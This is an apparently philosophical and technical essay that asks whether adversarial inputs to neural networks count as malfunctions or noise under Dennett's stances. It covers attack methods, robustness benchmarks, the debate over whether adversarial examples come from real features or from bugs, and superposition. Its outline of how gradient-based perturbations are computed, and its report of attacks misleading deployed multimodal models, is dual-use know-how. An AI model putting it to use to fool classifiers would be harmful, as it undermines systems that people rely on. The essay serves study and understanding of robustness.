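# Are adversarial inputs malfunctions or noise? Dennett's stances and real patterns applied to neural networks

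## The three stances and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has found, by search or optimization, to make a trained system fail. The best-known example starts with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, labels correctly. (An image classifier is a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each possible label.) An attacker then shifts the pixels by 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. No person can see the difference, but the label changes to "gibbon", as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. The altered picture comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which reports that classifiers make such mistakes with high confidence.

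In everyday terms, the classifier believes that the original photograph shows a panda. What it believes about the altered one is less clear. It may believe that the picture shows a gibbon. It may have no belief about the picture and merely output the word "gibbon". Or it may never have had beliefs about pandas, only about some arrangement of pixels that accompanies pandas in ordinary photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues leaned towards this last answer. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work on natural images but fail on images that hardly ever occur naturally.

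The right answer depends on what it takes to have a belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if describing it as having them predicts its behaviour well enough. On his account, a severe failure of prediction matters a good deal, because it might mean that the description was wrong, or only that it is a little rough.

### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do and called them stances.

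Using the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Anyone who looks at a thin branch and expects it to snap under the winter's snow is using it. Using the design stance means predicting from what a thing's parts are for, on the assumption that they work. Someone can predict that a match will light when struck without knowing any chemistry, as long as they know that matches are for lighting and that this one is in working order.

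We take the intentional stance when we ascribe beliefs and goals to a system and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Dennett's everyday example is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and a piece of cheese at another. We know which way the mouse will go without having studied mouse brains or this mouse's training, because we suppose that it sees both, wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat.

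Dennett's main example was a chess computer. Its opponent cannot follow the program step by step, so the best way to predict its move is to work out the most rational move and expect that one. This assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good enough to find the rational move. If either assumption fails, the predictor may have to change stance. Dennett thought it was misplaced to doubt whether the computer *really* has beliefs, because the predictions are the same whether we call them beliefs or "belief-analogues".

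The classifier fits this scheme, though its intentional description is a bit thin. On that description, it forms a belief about what a photograph shows and aims to report it correctly. Someone who adopts the description and looks at the photograph can predict "panda" without doing any of the network's arithmetic. A sceptic could reply that the design stance gives the same prediction just as easily, since engineers trained the network to reproduce human labels. The reply has less force against a program that plays Go or holds a conversation, where knowing what the system is for does not settle what it will do next. On the altered photograph, the same person predicts "panda" again and is wrong. Worse for the intentional description, the classifier's error seems irrational. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that it is not rational for a classifier to respond differently to two inputs when the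 difference between them is finer than the precision of the data.

Twenty years later, Dennett (1991) explained in *Real Patterns* what a belief is on this view. Beliefs are patterns in behaviour, and a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete listing. A pattern can be noisy, meaning that some of the data depart from it, and still be real and worth using.

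### What makes an input adversarial

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect in image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples"; Goodfellow and colleagues followed a year later with a fast way to produce them. The usual definition is a small optimization problem. Given an input *x*, find the perturbation *d* that does the following:

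maximize *L*(*x* + *d*), where no entry of *d* is larger than *e* in either direction

Here *x* is the original image, written as a list of pixel values. The perturbation *d* is a list of the same length, which the attacker adds to *x* pixel by pixel. *L* is the loss, the number that training reduces, and it is high when the network gives a low probability to the correct label. The bound *e* is the most that any pixel value may change, and *x* + *d* must still be a valid image.

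Using *L* here assumes that the correct label stays the same, because a change this small should not change what the picture shows. Nobody would dispute that for a panda and a bound of 0.007, but with a large enough *e* an attacker could paint a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct label.

Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce it. In one demonstration, they altered a varied set of photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly so that it labelled every one "ostrich".

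For a large network, nobody can find the exact maximum, so attackers approximate it. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step. It computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then changes every pixel by the full *e* in the direction that does. In a test on handwritten digits, the bound was large enough for the changes to be visible but small enough to leave the digits easy to read. The attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the direction after each one.

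Random changes of the same size have almost no effect by comparison. About as many pixels move in the direction that raises the loss as in the direction that lowers it, so the effects mostly cancel. The attacker instead moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. (Engineers also call random changes "noise", but here the word keeps Dennett's sense, the part of the data that a pattern description gets wrong.)

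Szegedy and colleagues compared random and adversarial changes to images of handwritten digits. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, two small networks made no errors on their training images after random changes with a typical size of 0.1, but got every image wrong after adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06. In another comparison, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right after random changes as large as the whole scale from black to white, which left the digits hardly readable.

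Training on random changes does not prepare a network for adversarial ones either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with a random shift of plus or minus *e* at each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits. A network trained on adversarial digits misclassified 17.9%.

### Average case and worst case

We therefore need to ask which inputs a claim about performance refers to. Average-case performance is how well a system does on inputs that come from some distribution, such as photographs of the kind people upload. Worst-case performance is how well it does when an opponent picks the input. A system can do well on average and fail completely in the worst case. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist attack, includes one ordinary network for reference. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, that network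 correctly labels 94.78% of the untouched test images but 0.0% under attack.

The second figure is a hybrid, because the test set still supplies the photographs and the opponent chooses only *d*. An opponent who could also choose the photograph would have an even easier time.

Researchers have raised worst-case accuracy substantially since 2013, mainly through adversarial training, which generates adversarial inputs during training and teaches the network the right answers to them. The top CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench gets 93.68% of untouched images right, and 73.71% when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image).

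ImageNet, with a thousand classes and larger photographs, is harder. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found that its most robust ImageNet model scores 78.80% on untouched images and 62.12% under attack, at the tighter bound of 4/255. The newest model on the list dated from 2024, but the best model in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), published in November, was about as strong, at 79.7% and 62.3%. Higher scores are probably possible, since one team that trained a much larger model on web-scale data beat the ImageNet record of its day by 11.4 points.

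An opponent limited to changes that are hard to see can still make a leading robust classifier fail on nearly four photographs in ten, about two of which it would have got wrong anyway. The true failure rate may be higher. An attack can only show that a harmful *d* exists, so a score under attack is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. RobustBench had to lower one CIFAR-10 model's score from 75.28% to 73.10% for this reason. Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. Across 30 robust ImageNet models, Bunzel found an average loss of about 8.5 points compared with ordinary models of the same architecture.

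Most deployed systems are not specialized robust classifiers, and large general-purpose models are still easy to mislead. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used subtle image changes to mislead GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with success rates of up to 97%.

### Three kinds of input

Tiny perturbations are the best-studied adversarial inputs, but a conclusion that holds for them may not hold for other kinds, at least two of which matter to the argument.

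One kind of adversarial input is a legal but strange situation. A Go program's opponent may place a stone wherever the rules allow, and can steer the game into a position that ordinary players almost never reach. Unlike an altered image, this position has no bound *e* on changes to pixels and no unaltered neighbouring input with a known right answer. The program's input includes the whole board, and we know that it went wrong because it lost. Human players have blind spots too, so this failure looks less alien than the misclassified panda.

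The other is the glitch token. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, from a vocabulary that engineers fix before training. Some of these tokens hardly appear in the training text, and when a user types one, the model may produce something bizarre. Nobody has disguised the input. The token is a valid part of the vocabulary, but the model had almost no chance to learn about it. It would be harsh to blame a person for not knowing a word they had never met, but a person would normally say they didn't know it and continue to talk sensibly.

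The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp, and a defence against one does not reliably protect against similar kinds. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two would confidently label differently, such as "lion" and "container ship". These pictures are not small edits of real photographs. Sixty people then judged the 1,008 resulting pictures, with ten people choosing between the two labels for each picture.

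The classifiers matched individual human choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is chance, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' result is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the experiment was designed so that the two classifiers disagreed on every picture. Whenever one matched a person's choice, the other did not, so their average had to be near 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier agreed with people more often than the others, but none did.

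A fairer measure uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So classifiers that resist tiny perturbations also match human judgments of strange pictures to some extent, but clearly less well than other people do.

### Malfunction, noise or out of bounds

One obvious verdict on the altered panda photograph that was classified as a gibbon is that the classifier malfunctioned. A malfunction is a failure to perform a function, so this verdict needs a standard that fixes the classifier's function, perhaps the designers' intention or the task it was trained on. If the verdict is right, we shouldn't explain the classifier's output by attributing beliefs to it, and we have to explain it from the design stance or the physical stance instead.

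The alternative is to call the failure noise. A punctual friend sometimes arrives late, and nobody concludes that "punctual" was false or that the friend has broken down. On this reading, the classifier believes what its pictures show, with exceptions. This is attractive in the average case, since an ordinary network classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. But an opponent can produce the exceptions at will. If any stranger could make a friend late for any appointment, by a method the friend never noticed, it would be much less clear what to call that friend.

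It may also be possible to avoid both verdicts with a domain restriction, which states the inputs for which a belief-and-goal description is meant to hold, such as "photographs that nobody has tampered with". Engineers accept a similar restriction when they use Newton's mechanics for bridges but not for objects moving near the speed of light. Physicists can say where Newton's mechanics stops working and why, though, whereas a restriction that someone adds after each new failure could protect any description from counterexamples. If the classifier fits the description only when nobody is trying to fool it, it is reasonable to doubt that it has beliefs about pandas.

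## When Dennett's method calls for a change of stance

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett distinguishes breakdowns, in which a part fails to work as designed, from design weaknesses, in which every part works as designed but the design does not produce the rational response. People often summarize his method as a rule to stop treating a system as rational and drop to the design stance when it malfunctions, but this treats both failures alike. A predictor needs to know which one has happened to choose the next stance.

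### The chess computer in detail

Suppose someone playing against the chess computer knows exactly how its program works. They can follow the program's instructions to work out its reply to any move. This is a prediction from the design stance, and it will come true if every part works as designed. The same computer can be divided into large parts, such as components that generate strategies and components that test their consequences, or into small ones, such as transistors and switches.

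Now suppose a transistor has burnt out. The prediction will probably fail, and studying the design longer would not have helped, because every design-stance prediction assumes that the parts work. Dennett concluded that we can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance. For example, a computer will not answer questions if it is unplugged or flooded. We could in principle predict a working computer's next chess move by tracing the electricity through it, but Dennett called this "a pointless and herculean labor".

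An opponent who instead looks for the most rational move has to consider the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), how it weighs them, the rules, and the computer's information, some of which may be wrong. For example, a computer with the information that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead might rationally choose a different move from one without it.

A breakdown can make both design-stance and intentional predictions wrong, since both assume that the machine works. A design weakness makes only intentional predictions wrong, because they also assume that the design is good. Suppose a chess program counts captured pieces carefully but gives too little weight to the safety of its king. A strong opponent expects it to defend the king, but it takes a pawn instead. The machine has not broken down, and anyone who had followed the program's instructions would have predicted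 the capture.

The one-line summary is therefore right about the stance for design weaknesses, though it calls them malfunctions, and wrong about the stance for breakdowns. For Dennett, an opponent uses the intentional stance, a redesigner the design stance and a repairman the physical stance. He regarded the choice of stance as practical, so one person can do all three jobs without contradiction.

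An intentional prediction can also fail when nothing is wrong with the chess computer. The position may have several equally good moves, or the opponent may be worse at chess than the computer and miss the best move. These explanations are hard to apply to the classifier that labels the altered panda "gibbon", since anyone can see that the image shows a panda.

### Designed failures and the size of the parts

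Dennett allowed one exception to the claim that only the physical stance predicts malfunctions: systems designed to malfunction after a certain time. If a manufacturer builds a lamp to fail after a thousand hours, anyone who knows the design can predict the failure from the design stance. The lamp has malfunctioned in that it no longer gives light, but it has also done what its maker intended. Which standard should count is a question for theories of function.

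A classifier could be like the lamp if an engineer secretly trained it to output "gibbon" for any picture with a yellow square in the corner. The engineer could then predict those errors from the design. Nobody trained GoogLeNet to misclassify the altered panda, so the exception does not cover that error.

Whether a fault counts as a breakdown or a design weakness also depends on how finely we divide the machine into parts. If a computer's divider looks up its answers in a table, the designer may have left out some entries. When we describe the computer in terms of multipliers and dividers, a part has failed, because the divider does not divide correctly. But if we mention only transistors and switches, every part works as designed and the design is bad. Both descriptions are correct. So a failed part does not always require the physical stance, since a more detailed account of the design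 may be enough.

The same ambiguity affects trained networks. When the classifier outputs "gibbon", its arithmetic is correct, but some larger part of the network, such as a group of units that normally respond to pandas, may be malfunctioning.

It is also unclear whose design we should consult. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) found two ways to spell out Dennett's design stance, only one of which also involves taking the intentional stance towards a designer. Engineers chose GoogLeNet's architecture, but training set its weights, so "works as designed" could mean different things on the two readings.

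### What to revise after a failed prediction

One wrong prediction does not normally make us abandon the intentional stance. Dennett observed that we take people's rationality so much for granted that we question it only after revising our assumptions about their information and goals. If someone does not react as we expected, we suppose that they did not hear, do not know English, or did not see something, or we change our minds about how much they want various things. Dennett mentioned information before goals, but did not insist on that order.

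Someone can fall for a trick without being irrational. Dennett was willing to keep ascribing beliefs to a mouse after people had tricked it into a stupid belief.

Revising the information we attribute to an agent can rescue almost any interpretation. *Real Patterns* gives an example of a rescue that goes too far, in which a woman is said not to have believed that the gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were chocolates in foil, because of some fantasy, and so on. Dennett counted an interpretation that needs this sort of defence as refuted.

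In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) also required a false belief to have a suitable history, made up mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man may falsely believe that there is a snake on the barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting less than a yard away.

When such revisions stop helping, we lower our estimate of the system's rationality. This can happen gradually. Dennett imagined a creature that infers "B" from "if A then B" and "A" on some subjects but not others. We could replace the general rule of logic with separate rules for the subjects on which it reasons well. But each added rule makes prediction more cumbersome, because we can no longer count on the creature's beliefs, desires and actions to fit together. Eventually we give up the assumption of rationality and predict from the design stance instead.

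Dennett's example of this last step is an asylum attendant dealing with an "obsessively countersuggestive" patient, one who compulsively does the opposite of what people suggest. The attendant might get the patient to eat by telling him not to. The attendant has stopped reasoning with the patient and is using a known pattern in the patient's responses, which Dennett called "a species of design stance". The term is loose here, since the attendant may not know how the patient's mind works or what its parts are for. But this example means that we can leave the intentional stance without knowing the mechanism, provided that the failures are regular enough to learn.

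### Stich's lemonade seller

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) objected that we do not treat ordinary mistakes this way. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change, the customer supposes that the boy still finds mental arithmetic hard, not that he believes quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to steal the two cents. The customer questions the boy's reasoning immediately and still thinks of him as having beliefs.

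Stich objected to the order of revision, and also to the idea that only ideally rational systems have beliefs. Such a system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs, so it could never overlook a consequence or make a mistake in a calculation, as people often do. He described an astronaut who sends a spacecraft into a spin, perhaps because he miscalculated a setting by hand, or perhaps because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Both are good explanations, and both mention beliefs. If only ideal reasoners had beliefs, Stich argued, psychologists who study human errors of reasoning would be talking nonsense. Stich (1985) later argued that philosophers had not ruled out that experiments could reveal irrationality.

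Stich did accept that some mistakes are hard to describe in terms of beliefs. In his example, Otto has to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto has memorized the instruction, sees the light and is paying attention, but says that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would accept this explanation, and we would look for a hidden motive. Stich explained the difference by saying that we measure other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal. We can easily understand the boy's mistake because we have all got a sum wrong, but we cannot imagine making Otto's.

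Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, replied that the boy's mistake is harder to describe than it looks. If the customer points it out, we expect the boy to be surprised and embarrassed and to hand over the two cents, because we still ascribe many sensible beliefs and desires to him, including the belief that he had given the right change and the desire not to cheat. But it is hard to say exactly what he believed as he gave the change. Dennett also denied that being rational meant believing every consequence of one's beliefs. He used "rational" as a general term of approval for good thinking, without tying it to a particular formal theory.

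In another paper from the same year, which Stich quotes, Dennett also conceded that in practice we correct our predictions using what we have learned about how people tend to think, but he said this knowledge is added to an underlying assumption of rationality. In an earlier footnote, a chess player warns that someone will forget about a knight once the queen moves. Dennett thought rigorous support would turn such a warning into a prediction from the design or physical stance.

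Stich seems to be right that we often blame someone's reasoning first, at least when the mistake is a familiar one. But Dennett's reply explains why the boy's mistake does so little to change our view of him, since almost everything else we expect of him still depends on treating him as rational.

Neither of them helps the classifier much. Unlike the boy, who corrects himself on a second look, it will label the same altered picture "gibbon" every time. Stich's standard may even be the harder one for it to meet, because no human viewer can imagine mistaking that panda for a gibbon.

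### Whether the rule changed later

*True Believers* keeps the 1971 rule. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But Dennett wrote that we have to go back to the physical stance to predict what the clock will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium.

The helium interferes with the parts of a clock that may have been working perfectly before. An adversarial input is also an extreme condition that a working system encounters, but the altered photograph does not change any of the network's weights, and the classifier will process the next ordinary photograph as usual.

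*True Believers* adds a claim about the beliefs themselves. Fatigue, malfunction and imperfect design all put people into states that the intentional stance cannot describe properly, just as no ordinary wiring diagram describes a partly melted amplifier. Dennett held that in these cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs the person has, rather than a fact we are unable to discover. He still considered it an objective fact that the person is in such a state. In 1971 he had already written that some conflicts between what people say and what it would be rational to believe have no coherent intentional description.

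*Real Patterns* repeats the rule twenty years later, using a chess computer built in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off, and a single rule determines each cell's next state from its eight neighbours. A huge arrangement of cells can work as a computer and play chess. Dennett warned that predictions about it could again go wrong through design weakness, because its chess program was far from rational, or through breakdown, because stray debris drifted in and broke the machine.

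### What a lower stance costs

A footnote in *Real Patterns* ranks the stances by predictive power. Physical-stance predictions trump design-stance predictions, which trump intentional-stance ones. If two correctly applied stances give different predictions, we should trust the lower one, because each step up adds an assumption that might be false. Dennett added that lower stances lose what he called portability and require more computation, usually an unbearable amount.

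In the Game of Life, predictions from the physical stance are perfect because the rule has no exceptions. But predicting one move by a chess-playing pattern of cells would mean calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, while an opponent can look for the best move in their head. The opponent's reasoning also works against any good chess player, whereas the calculation applies to only one arrangement of cells.

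Computation is hardly an obstacle with an image classifier, because anyone with a copy of the network can run it on the altered panda and get "gibbon" almost at once. Running the network is the modern equivalent of following a program's instructions, so the result is a design-stance prediction. It takes precedence over the intentional-stance prediction whenever the two differ. Ascribing beliefs to the classifier might therefore seem unnecessary.

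But a copy gives only one answer at a time. It does not show what a different classifier will do, or what the pictures that this one labels "panda" have in common. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought that such unity was what justified ascribing beliefs. If an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical, we gain nothing by adding that it wants food. But if it gets food in many ways, in response to many different signs, the idea that it wants food unites behaviour that no single mechanical description covers.

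Bennett also quotes Dennett's 1988 remark that finding a "much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against an intentional one. Explaining the network's output as a long list of multiplications is not simple, so being able to run the network does not show that it has no beliefs. We would have more reason to doubt that it has beliefs if we discovered that the classifier outputs "panda" whenever a picture contains a certain black-and-white texture.

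### Meeting an adversarial input

An interpreter who expected "panda" and got "gibbon" can first check for a hardware fault by running the same picture through another copy of the network on another machine. If the answer is "gibbon" again, a faulty chip is not the cause. Adversarial inputs can fool a network running on working hardware, so this check will usually rule out a hardware fault. But the check does not show whether some larger part that the network learned has failed.

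We can next try revising the information we ascribe to the classifier. Perhaps it misperceived the picture and correctly reported what it seemed to see. Bennett allowed for errors like this. If an animal that usually catches flies snaps at a piece of bark in the wind, we can say it took the bark for a fly because the situation resembled, for that animal, ones in which there was a fly. The situations need to be similar for the animal, not for us. So the altered panda could be a case of misperception even though people see nothing like a gibbon in it, if it resembles a gibbon to the network, which depends on what happens inside the network. Without such a resemblance, the ascribed misperception would be no better than the chocolates in foil.

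An interpreter could also revise the goal attributed to the classifier. Perhaps it only aimed to match arrangements of pixels to labels, not to report what a picture shows. Its answer would then be less irrational, but the new description should also predict some failures. When Szegedy and colleagues made a classifier label a whole set of different photographs "ostrich", an interpreter could have invented a reason for each one afterwards without getting any better at predicting the next.

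If neither revision works, the interpreter has to assume less rationality. They could add an exception for pictures that an attacker has altered, much as Dennett patched the logic of his imaginary creature, or they could change to the design stance. The attacker has usually taken the design stance already. Dennett's chess player took the intentional stance because they could not hope to win by studying the program, but Goodfellow and colleagues fooled the classifier by using its arithmetic to calculate how each pixel affected the loss.

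Someone sorting holiday photographs with the same classifier can still predict that it will label pictures of pandas "panda", and will usually be right. On Dennett's view, this person and the attacker can use different stances without contradiction. Whether the classifier really has the beliefs that the person sorting photographs ascribes to it depends on whether its errors under attack are malfunctions or noise that the description can tolerate.

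## What an adversarial input does inside a network

Whether the altered panda resembles a gibbon to the network depends on what the perturbation does inside the network, and researchers disagree about that. Some think it adds real evidence of a gibbon, of a kind that people cannot see. Others think it triggers many small unwanted signals, which add up to a false reading of "gibbon". It may also exploit a quirk of one network.

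### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Researchers used to think adversarial examples were mainly aberrations caused by the very large number of dimensions in an image or by accidents of the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they have learned something true about the data.

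"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that takes an image and returns a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. A feature is useful if this number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make, and non-robust if the attacker can destroy or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use both kinds. Training does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over a faint pattern of pixels that predicts "cat" equally well.

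To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They chose a new label for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image very slightly so that an ordinary network would give it that label, and stored it under the new label. A picture that anyone would call a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

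When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, the fresh network got 63.3% of the untouched test images right, although a person who studied the same training set would learn nothing useful about cats. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. In a harder version, each class had one fixed new label, so all the dogs might be labelled cats. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call every dog in the test a cat. The fresh network still got 43.7% right.

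The perturbations were almost the only thing in the training images from which the network could have learned the correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures and help to classify them. If so, the altered panda image may contain a pattern that is a sign of gibbons in ordinary photographs, and the network responds to it much as it learned to.

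This would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another trained separately. Both networks learned from similar data, so they probably picked up similar hidden patterns.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust network used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without any adversarial examples, resisted attacks fairly well. So the vulnerability seems to depend partly on the data, not only on the network or the training method.

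### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features, which the fresh network could have learned from instead. Goh estimated that these traces explained at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. This objection is weaker against the harder version, where the robust features mostly pointed to the wrong class.

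Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it too did well on correctly labelled test images. Wallace regarded the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Those errors contain information about what that model has learned, which a new network can learn from them. This makes the original result less surprising but does not refute it, since a network's ordinary errors might come from the same hidden patterns.

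Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by constructing adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful patterns. An ordinary attack changes the image in whatever way makes the target network give the wrong label. Nakkiran's attack also required ten other networks, trained on the same task, to keep giving the right label. Any change that looked like real evidence for the wrong label would presumably have misled those networks too, so the attack avoided such changes.

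This attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as an ordinary attack, but it fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with these images, giving each one the label of the next class. A new network trained on them labelled only 2.5% of the unaltered test images correctly and gave 75.9% the label of the next class. It had learned from the visible content of the pictures, as a person would have.

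Nakkiran also described a task with no hidden patterns to exploit. The network has to tell black squares from white ones, with a little random variation in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A very simple classifier can do this and resist large attacks. But when Nakkiran trained a network until it had memorized almost all the training labels, including the wrong ones, a tiny perturbation could change its answer for almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. The vulnerability came from fitting the errors in the labels.

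Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such examples exist, and had allowed for other causes in their original paper. They claimed that fixing the bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features will remain.

A network could therefore label two altered pictures of a panda "gibbon" for different reasons, even if the pictures look identical to us. One might contain patterns that occur in pictures of gibbons, while the other might exploit an accident of that network's weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the second kind "adversarial bugs". Testing a picture on separately trained networks is a rough way to tell which kind it is, since the bugs that Nakkiran found hardly ever transferred to other networks.

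It is also unclear what the hidden patterns are. They could be accidental regularities of a dataset, unrelated to the animals. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of features people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If that is right, the network's standards of resemblance are closer to ours than they seem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) is more sceptical of the patterns, and argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

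### How overlapping features interfere

Even if the hidden patterns are real, we still need to know how a network stores them and why a small change in the picture can have a large effect. The superposition account is an attempt to explain both.

Each layer of a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, called activations. A list of 512 numbers can be thought of as a point in a space with 512 dimensions. Many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. The layer's activations are then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

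If the directions are all perpendicular, the next layer can read each feature without interference from the others. But a 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 perpendicular directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has to tell 1,000 ImageNet classes apart using 512 numbers. Some of the directions it uses for the classes must therefore overlap.

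*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The networks represent features as directions that are only roughly perpendicular, and a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of these.

In one example, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Overlap does less harm when features are rare, because two overlapping features seldom occur together.

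The cost of overlap is interference. Suppose the next layer wants to know how strongly feature *j* is present. It measures the activations along the direction of *j*, and gets

*a*ⱼ + the sum, over every other feature *i*, of *a*ᵢ × (*f*ᵢ · *f*ⱼ)

Here *a*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present and *f*ᵢ is its direction. The product *f*ᵢ · *f*ⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. For directions of length one, it is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they point away from each other. The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference.

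A network can suppress small amounts of interference. It adds a number called a bias to the reading, then replaces any negative result with zero. If the network has learned a bias of −0.5, a reading below 0.5 has no effect on later layers. Real signals also become weaker by 0.5, but suppressing the interference often matters more.

For example, suppose *j* is a feature for gibbon faces and the picture shows no gibbon, so *a*ⱼ is 0. Suppose also that 400 other features overlap with *j*, and that each adds or subtracts 0.01, which takes only an activation of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.1. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically about 0.2 (0.01 times the square root of 400). This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the network registers no gibbon face. A random total would exceed the threshold only about once in 160 pictures.

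An attacker can choose the signs. If all 400 contributions are positive, the total is 400 × 0.01 = 4.0, eight times the threshold. The attacker doesn't need to align them all. If 226 are positive and 174 are negative, the total is 0.52, which is enough for the network to begin to register a gibbon face that is not there.

So the bias that absorbs random disturbances fails against deliberately chosen ones. Ordinary training does not penalize this, because it reduces errors on the training data, where such combinations hardly ever occur. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest thinking of ordinary training as reducing average interference and adversarial training as reducing worst-case interference. They offer this as an intuition and do not derive it.

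The same arithmetic applies to pixels, but Stevinson and colleagues argue that superposition explains which directions are sensitive. Superposition could also let an error grow, because the false signals from one layer enter the next layer's input, where an attacker can exploit interference again.

### Tests on small networks

In small artificial networks, researchers know what all the features are and can measure superposition directly. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks to compress and reconstruct lists of features, then attacked them with perturbations a tenth the size of an average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and the increase closely followed the number of features per dimension. But Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far superposition causes adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations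 that don't involve it.

Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment by training 30 networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied how often each feature was present, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. The correlation between the two was about 0.99 with the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used.

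They also tested the reverse direction by training the networks on a mixture of normal and adversarial inputs. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

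Stevinson and colleagues studied classification, which is closer to the panda case. Each input consisted of separate pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct answer after every attack instead of assuming that a small change had left it the same. The network had to compress the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes.

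They derived the most effective attack from the way the classes overlapped. To turn class *j* into class *k*, the attacker changes each piece of evidence, including evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to how far its direction points towards *k* and away from *j*. They then ran a standard attack that didn't use this derivation and compared its direction with the derived one. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, while random perturbations scored 0.

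When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network kept the classes perpendicular, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. An attacker could change the network's answer only by changing the evidence so much that the correct answer changed too.

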